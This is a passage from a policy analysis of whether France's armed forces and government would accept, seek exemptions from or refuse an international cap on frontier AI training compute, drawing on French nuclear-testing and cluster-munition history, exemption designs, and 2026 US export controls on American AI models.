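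The disagreement about Europe could affect whether France accepts limits on frontier AI. A president who wanted to build sovereign AI through EFAI and the EU would negotiate alongside Germany and other countries that had already supported international oversight. One who preferred a national programme would have fewer partners to satisfy, and would probably be more sympathetic to the view that foreign inspectors should be kept away from French computers. Fear of upheaval might lead either president to support limits, but it could just as easily lead to spending on training and unemployment benefits.

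The new president would inherit few obligations and could ignore the Paris Call without withdrawing from anything or asking Parliament. If Burnham pursues a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, France may have to take a position on stronger rules soon after the election, under a president with no record on the subject.

### Does defence explain French caution?

There is so far no direct evidence that military concerns influenced these decisions. No French official appears to have cited the armed forces as a reason for opposing binding rules in 2023, staying off the September list or leaving limits out of the Paris Call.

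Industry's influence is the best-documented explanation. It accounts for the 2023 dispute and is visible in the Paris Call's concern for a predictable regulatory framework, legal certainty and the benefits of open models. It explains France's absence in September less well. The Netherlands signed even though the Dutch company ASML had become Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. Germany, which had joined France in opposing strict rules in 2023, also signed. France accepted independent testing just seven weeks later.

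A wish to lead the diplomacy fits France's position in September better. France was then promoting its own Security Council meeting and coalition on children. Soon afterwards, it worked with the September organisers on its own declaration, which praised their text. This explanation is an inference from timing, and nobody in Paris seems to have confirmed it.

The case for a defence motive is also circumstantial. The armed forces ministry had designated defence AI an essential security interest three months before the September Call, and Macron held a defence council on AI the month after it. More suggestively, the Paris Call drops the September Call's proposed institution that could enable verification, the part most likely to affect Asgard one day. But Macron had another good reason to drop it, because he wanted American companies and a senior American official to take part while Washington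 was reluctant to accept international controls. If French security officials had been determined to keep inspection off the agenda, they would probably also have removed the reference to verification from the French text.

The absence of public objections is weaker evidence about defence than about industry. Mistral's chief executive complains about rules in public, while generals and intelligence officials can object inside the government without any public record. They have also had little reason to object so far. The September Call would not have restricted any military training run, and the Paris Call leaves oversight of developers to national authorities. If French negotiators in future talks tried to limit verification to commercial developers, that would be the first documented sign of a defence motive.

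## How France might refuse, seek an exemption or accept

France's declarations on AI are too mild to show what terms its armed forces would demand for a real limit, but its record in arms control is more useful. France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and agreed in 2008 to give up most of its cluster munitions, and each time it made sure it kept what its forces most wanted.

### One last series of nuclear tests

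France suspended nuclear testing in April 1992. Until then it had relied on tests to develop warheads that were safe and would work (CEA historical panel, 2026). The next year President Mitterrand agreed with President Clinton to seek a complete ban. But in June 1995 the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests in the South Pacific. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995), his military advisers had strongly recommended them because scientists needed data to replace live tests with computer simulations. Chirac wanted to finish in time to sign the ban.

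According to CEA's *La signature du TICE par la France* (2026), France considered this last series indispensable before it could switch permanently to its Simulation programme. The Irish Times' *Relived Chirac says French N tests are over* reported that the programme would cost 10 billion francs and was expected to be ready by 2002. The tests caused protests around the world and divided the European Union. France stopped after six, and on 29 January 1996 Chirac told television viewers that the series had given the country a reliable and modern defence for the long term. France signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

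The condition France secured was a substitute for testing, which it built itself, rather than an exemption in the treaty. It even campaigned for the "zero option", a ban on all nuclear explosions however small, while some other states wanted to keep low-power tests. The CEA, which designs French warheads, is not a neutral source on this history. French negotiators had wanted to allow small explosions until August 1995. The change made sense because, once France had its test data, a loophole for small tests would probably have helped other nuclear powers more than France.

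The AI equivalent would be a transition period in which Mistral, or AMIAD on Asgard, trained one last large model before the limit took effect. The ministry would keep the weights permanently. Other governments might agree to this if the limit was mainly meant to stop an expensive race. They would find it much harder if they thought the training itself was dangerous, because every country would want its own last run.

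The comparison fails in other ways too. Simulation could replace nuclear testing, but training is already a computation and has no similar substitute. France had carried out about 200 tests before 1995 and was preserving an arsenal it already had, whereas it has yet to train a model at the frontier. Because seismographs can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, France could promise to stop testing without opening its warhead laboratories to anyone, but a training run produces no comparable signal.

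France doesn't always insist on equal treatment. It ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and dismantled its test site, even though the United States and China signed the treaty but never ratified it. The treaty is still not in force.

### The shells that France kept

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and kill civilians years later. In February 2007 France and 45 other states promised to negotiate a ban on those that cause unacceptable harm, and they agreed on a convention in Dublin in May 2008. Garriaud-Maylam (2009), in *Ratification de la convention sur les armes à sous-munitions*, a report to the French Senate, listed what France had and what it would lose:

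| Weapon | French stock | Submunitions in each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26 rocket | 22,000 | 644 | Destroy |
| OGR artillery shell | 13,000 | 63 | Destroy |
| Apache missile, for attacking runways | 100 | 10 | Keep |
| BONUS anti-tank shell | 3,750 | 2 | Keep |

France therefore gave up about 15 million submunitions and kept 8,500. BONUS survived because the convention does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it meets five conditions together:

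- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each weighs more than 4 kg
- each can detect and attack a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each can also deactivate itself electronically

BONUS is a "sensor-fuzed" weapon whose two submunitions each search for a vehicle and attack it. Apache carries too many submunitions for this exception, but each weighs more than 20 kg, which is too heavy to count as a submunition under the convention.

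The convention allows no reservations, so any weapon France wanted to keep after joining had to fall outside the definition of banned weapons. French diplomats worked on the text with a group of mostly European governments that wanted to reconcile humanitarian aims with military commitments. The exception applies to a type of weapon, so other parties may own similar shells too. French law later copied the convention's definition exactly, according to the Sénat.

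France secured a second condition, especially important for NATO, that lets its forces fight alongside those of countries outside the convention, even if those allies use cluster munitions. An AI treaty would need a similar clause. Otherwise, French officers might have to leave an allied headquarters whose command system ran on a model above the cap.

France gave up little by accepting the ban on cluster munitions. Garriaud-Maylam notes that it had used them in only two confirmed missions, both in the 1991 Gulf War, and had none in production or development. The M-26 was unreliable, and the army had bought it to stop massed Soviet armour. The foreign and defence ministers announced the M-26's withdrawal during the Dublin conference, before they had seen the final text. France accepted the ban even though the United States, Russia and China did not, and 49 of the 85 states that had owned such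 weapons had still not signed in 2009.

General-purpose AI is becoming more useful to the French forces, so they would not give it up so readily. An exemption would also be harder to define. An inspector can open a BONUS shell and count two submunitions, but can't tell from a language model's weights whether it will draft contracts or direct robots. The Dublin negotiators were protecting a shell already in service, whereas an AI exemption would have to protect systems that nobody has designed yet.

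### Four ways to protect the armed forces

A cap near the frontier would barely affect French military AI, so the design of an exemption matters mainly under a low cap, such as the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ FLOP.

A blanket defence exemption would put all military AI outside the agreement. France would keep Asgard, its secrecy and the right to train models of any size for its armed forces. The other parties would have no assurance about what the French, American and Chinese armed forces were building.

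A blanket exemption would also be easy to abuse. A ministry could order a general-purpose model "for defence", let a company train it on an exempt cluster and then let the company sell a version to banks. Since Asgard isn't reserved for the armed forces, civilian engineers would have a legitimate reason to use it. Inspectors might catch someone copying the weights, but they would struggle to catch distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A government with more money could lease a commercial data centre and declare it a military base.

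An exemption by use would cover only specified military products, as European law roughly does. To make it work for training, negotiators could define the exempt models by their technical features, as they did with BONUS. A model might qualify if it was trained only on sensor data, could produce only target labels or steering commands, and had fewer than a set number of weights.

An exemption for models used in drones, sonar and aiming devices would let France keep that work, and other parties would lose little, since these models can't write code or plan an operation. But most of them need so little compute that they would be legal anyway. The exemption would be useful only if it also covered planning and decision support, and then a government could describe almost any general model as military. The nuclear safeguards system has a similar gap. A state without nuclear weapons may withdraw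 uranium from normal inspection to fuel a submarine, and critics have long warned that it could use the uranium for a bomb.

Under a declared quota, each state could use a fixed amount of military compute each year and keep the purpose secret. A quota of 10²⁵ FLOP would let France keep about 800 H100-class chips training all year at 40% utilisation. Other parties would have to tolerate some secret training but would know its maximum size.

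The quota would need a separate limit on the size of each run, because France could otherwise use a whole year's allowance on one model with more than three times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The quota would also have to shrink each year as training methods improve. States could cheat by labelling military runs as civilian ones below the cap, or by pooling their quotas with allies.

For years, the French navy resented the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 for giving France the same quota as Italy. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A compute quota would probably produce a similar ranking, with France far below the United States and China.

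Under the last design, the French forces would obey the cap without exemption, and in exchange they could use the best models that anyone else was allowed to have. France would keep much of the practical benefit without paying for the training. The countries with those models would lose some of their advantage and face a greater risk of having the weights stolen. France could abuse the arrangement by distilling the models into products for Mistral to sell, and the supplier could abuse it by giving France a weaker version.

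The table applies the four designs to three possible projects under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Design | Small aiming model on Asgard | General model on Asgard, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Mistral's next civilian model, 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, unless the ministry presents it as military |
| Exemption by use | Allowed | Banned under a narrow definition | Banned |
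| Quota of 10²⁵ FLOP a year | Allowed | Allowed if the limit on each run is high enough | Banned |
| Guaranteed access | Allowed | Banned, but France can use a foreign model | Banned, and Mistral might lose the ministry's business |

None of these designs would clearly allow Mistral's general training to continue. A quota is probably the best compromise for the ministry, because it would permit a useful military model and give other countries a number to check. Guaranteed access could be even better if France believed the guarantee.

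### Would France trust a guarantee of access?

France has turned down a similar offer before. In December 1962 President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its nuclear submarines, and he offered France the same terms. De Gaulle refused in January 1963 because he wanted a deterrent that no ally could withhold. Britain still relies on American missiles, and the arrangement has survived every change of government since. Guaranteed access can therefore last for decades, but the French armed forces based their nuclear doctrine on doing without it.

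Access to AI can end quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for all its customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on 13 June. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the next day. Macron called the measure "strictly nationalist" and began looking for an alternative, according to Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* (2026).

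The government lifted the short-lived ban on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Europeans have drawn the wrong lesson from the order. He describes it as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) by an administration whose only tool was export controls. He says the White House could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without making its most profitable companies switch off their services.

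He is probably right about the motive. But a defence planner has to worry about accidents as well as blackmail, and two and a half weeks without a cyber-defence model could be disastrous in a war. The order also cut off American customers, so even a sincere promise to treat France as well as the United States would not have kept the models running.

The allies have tried to get something firmer. At the G7 summit in France that month, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Reiners reports that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since. In his account of the EU joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American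 export controls on chips. The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, then went to Washington to sign. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal promise of it.

France and its partners could therefore protect their freedom to sell but not their right to buy. This discouraging result is the best recent evidence on whether guaranteed access is credible.

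Companies can restrict access too, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. In February it had refused a Pentagon demand to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A company that refuses its own government's armed forces could also refuse France's, whatever the two governments had agreed.

A guarantee would be stronger if the supplier had something to lose by breaking it. Chatham House suggests that middle powers should specialise until they are indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands holds such a position through ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines. France has nothing comparable and would have to rely on its EU partners to threaten retaliation.

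The best protection would be a copy of the weights on French soil. The supplier could encrypt them, but if it can withhold the key, France still depends on a foreign decision. If France alone holds the key, the supplier can't stop France from modifying, distilling or leaking the model. The United States would probably let France hold the key alone only for older models, which would be close to what France can already download.

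### Why the armed forces might block an agreement

French generals would have a good case against a low cap. A freeze on AI would confirm that France was behind, unlike the end of its nuclear tests, which confirmed its place among the nuclear powers. Neither the United States nor China has offered a guarantee of access that a prudent defence minister would rely on.

Joining a treaty might also be a mistake that France could not correct. If it stayed out and regretted it, it could still join later, but if it joined and a rival cheated, it would have to rebuild its teams, computers and suppliers while the rival moved further ahead. Many of Mistral's researchers would presumably have found other jobs or emigrated by then. Inspectors do not yet have reliable ways to examine individual training runs, which weakens the usual argument for arms control, that they would notice cheating in time.

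The armed forces would not have to prove any of this publicly. They could tell the president in a defence council that the treaty exposed nuclear or intelligence secrets, and few ministers could contradict them. In 1995 Chirac followed his military advisers on nuclear tests even though the decision damaged France's relations with much of the world. A Sénat report later that year argued that the tests were consistent with French non-proliferation policy.

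### Why a limit on rivals could protect France

The first argument for the opposing case is that France is very unlikely to win an unrestricted race, so it would lose much less than the United States by giving it up. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and projects that five American companies will make capital investments of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of them in AI infrastructure. The French ministry's AI budget is tiny by comparison.

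*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that states might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In its model, two superpowers each choose to race or pause. A state scores 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If either loses control of the technology, both suffer harm of size C. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing is the better choice for each superpower when C is high enough, though the temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level.

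Roussel and colleagues don't model countries like France. But their scores can be applied roughly to a country that is certain to lose:

- if the superpowers race, its expected score is 0.85 × (1 − W) − 0.15 × C
- if both pause, its score is 1 − W

The second score is higher for any positive value of C. A superpower might accept a 15% risk of catastrophe for a chance of winning, but France would run the same risk without that chance. The calculation leaves out the benefits France might get from rapid progress, such as better medicines, and assumes that neither superpower cheats. It still suggests that France should want a mutual pause sooner than the United States or China would.

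A limit could also protect the nuclear deterrent. France keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times and relies on nobody finding it. More capable AI might help a rival combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones, or break into the networks that carry the president's orders. Seawater would still hide a submarine very well, and nobody knows how much AI will improve the search. But France has spent decades and a large part of its defence budget on this force, so it has more to lose from such advances than a country without one.

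This case depends on the limit binding the rivals. If it does, the case seems stronger than the generals' objections when the cap is near the frontier, since France would give up almost nothing it could otherwise have. The case is weaker for a cap as low as MIRI's, because France would immediately lose Mistral's future models in return for protection from dangers that might never appear.

### A limit that binds the United States and China equally

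If the United States and China accepted the same limit for their companies and armed forces, then asked others to join, France would be under strong pressure to agree. Scher and colleagues' draft would keep AI chips from countries that did not join, so France might be unable to replace Asgard if it stayed out.

Judging by its interests and past conduct, the French defence establishment would probably accept a cap near the frontier and bargain over inspection. It would want trusted inspectors, escorts and a French seat on the governing council. Under a much lower cap, it would probably ask for a military quota and a final training run, comparable to the last series of nuclear tests that France began in 1995.

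France might also ask for a blanket exemption out of habit. That would be a mistake, because an exemption is worth most to the state with the most computers. The Pentagon could take over part of a huge commercial data-centre industry, while the French ministry would have only Asgard and whatever it could rent from Mistral. In this scenario France would be safer with the equivalent of the zero option, in which no country's armed forces could exceed the cap. It is much less certain that the officials in charge of Asgard would agree.

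### Frontier laboratories for two countries only

In another version, the United States and China would keep their frontier laboratories, perhaps under joint supervision, and all other countries would promise not to build any. The two governments might find this easier to negotiate because it would mostly restrict other countries.

France would be one of the countries with the most to lose from limits on frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a boundary case between frontier countries and the rest. Mistral trains general-purpose models, but all are estimated to have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, California's threshold for a frontier model. A treaty that capped training compute at that threshold would stop Mistral just as it was trying to exceed it.

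France has refused this sort of arrangement before. It never signed the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it continued such tests until 1974. It also stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, even though that treaty allowed it to keep its weapons. French governments saw both treaties as attempts by the superpowers to entrench an order that suited them.

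Some researchers think middle powers should accept a subordinate position and bargain for good terms. Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and argues that middle powers should use their leverage, since the United States needs their help to beat China. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by Alex Amadori and co-authors, calls reliance on a superpower the "Vassal's Wager". The wager can succeed only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a major war. Even then, the weaker country would have no recourse if the superpower violated its sovereignty.

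The French armed forces would very probably urge the president to refuse. This is also an inference, but it has more historical support than the others. They might relent if France received the weights of each new model and a veto over changes to the treaty, though the United States and China would have little reason to grant either. Even if France refused to sign, it could still train nothing above the limit for years because it lacked the money and chips.

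### A pact among middle powers

In 2025, Amadori and co-authors, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed instead that middle powers form a coalition that could prevent anyone, including a superpower, from developing superintelligence. Members would accept inspections similar to those in the MIRI draft and then pressure others to join.

The coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, the members would respond together so that it could not punish them one at a time. They would move from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

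Nothing would take effect until the members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. This protects early members from the burdens of a coalition too weak to succeed. The population requirement is demanding because it amounts to about 1.6 billion people, and the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and South Korea have fewer than 750 million between them. The coalition would need India, or several other large countries whose security interests differ greatly from France's.

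In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht respects the proposal's honesty but calls it an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps". He thinks each member would gain much by defecting. If Japan kept buying American AI while France boycotted it, for example, Japanese companies would get better tools and American goodwill. He also argues that governments struggling to defend their own interests will not spend their scarce influence on a global mission, and that the attempt would outrage Washington. He would rather safety advocates helped middle powers resist misuse of AI and develop their own strategies.

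Amadori and co-authors could reply that preventing superintelligence is in the national interest, because a middle power would be helpless once someone else had it. The disagreement depends largely on how likely and how close that outcome is. Even a ruinous embargo might be justified if superintelligence were two years away, but if it were decades away or impossible, France would have broken with its main ally for nothing. Leicht concedes that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have leverage, though he thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

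Even people who accept the danger could reasonably doubt that the pact would work, because its members would have very little binding law to build on. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were legally binding, and that none outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. They think middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories but can build the machinery such treaties would need.

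The French defence establishment would probably firmly oppose the coercive version, though this is also an inference. The armed forces would have to limit their own AI first, while the United States, China and Russia remained free to develop theirs. They would be threatening the country that supplies their chips and much of the intelligence that NATO relies on. They would also dislike a rule that treats research as an armed attack, since another government could use it against France.

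French officials would find a pact to build AI together much more attractive. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for one, and the European laboratory that Macron launched in December applies a similar idea to civilian research. Members could agree on a common safety limit and share the models they trained below it, so France would gain access to other members' models in return for its restraint. The ministry would probably support that if it could keep its own copy of the weights.
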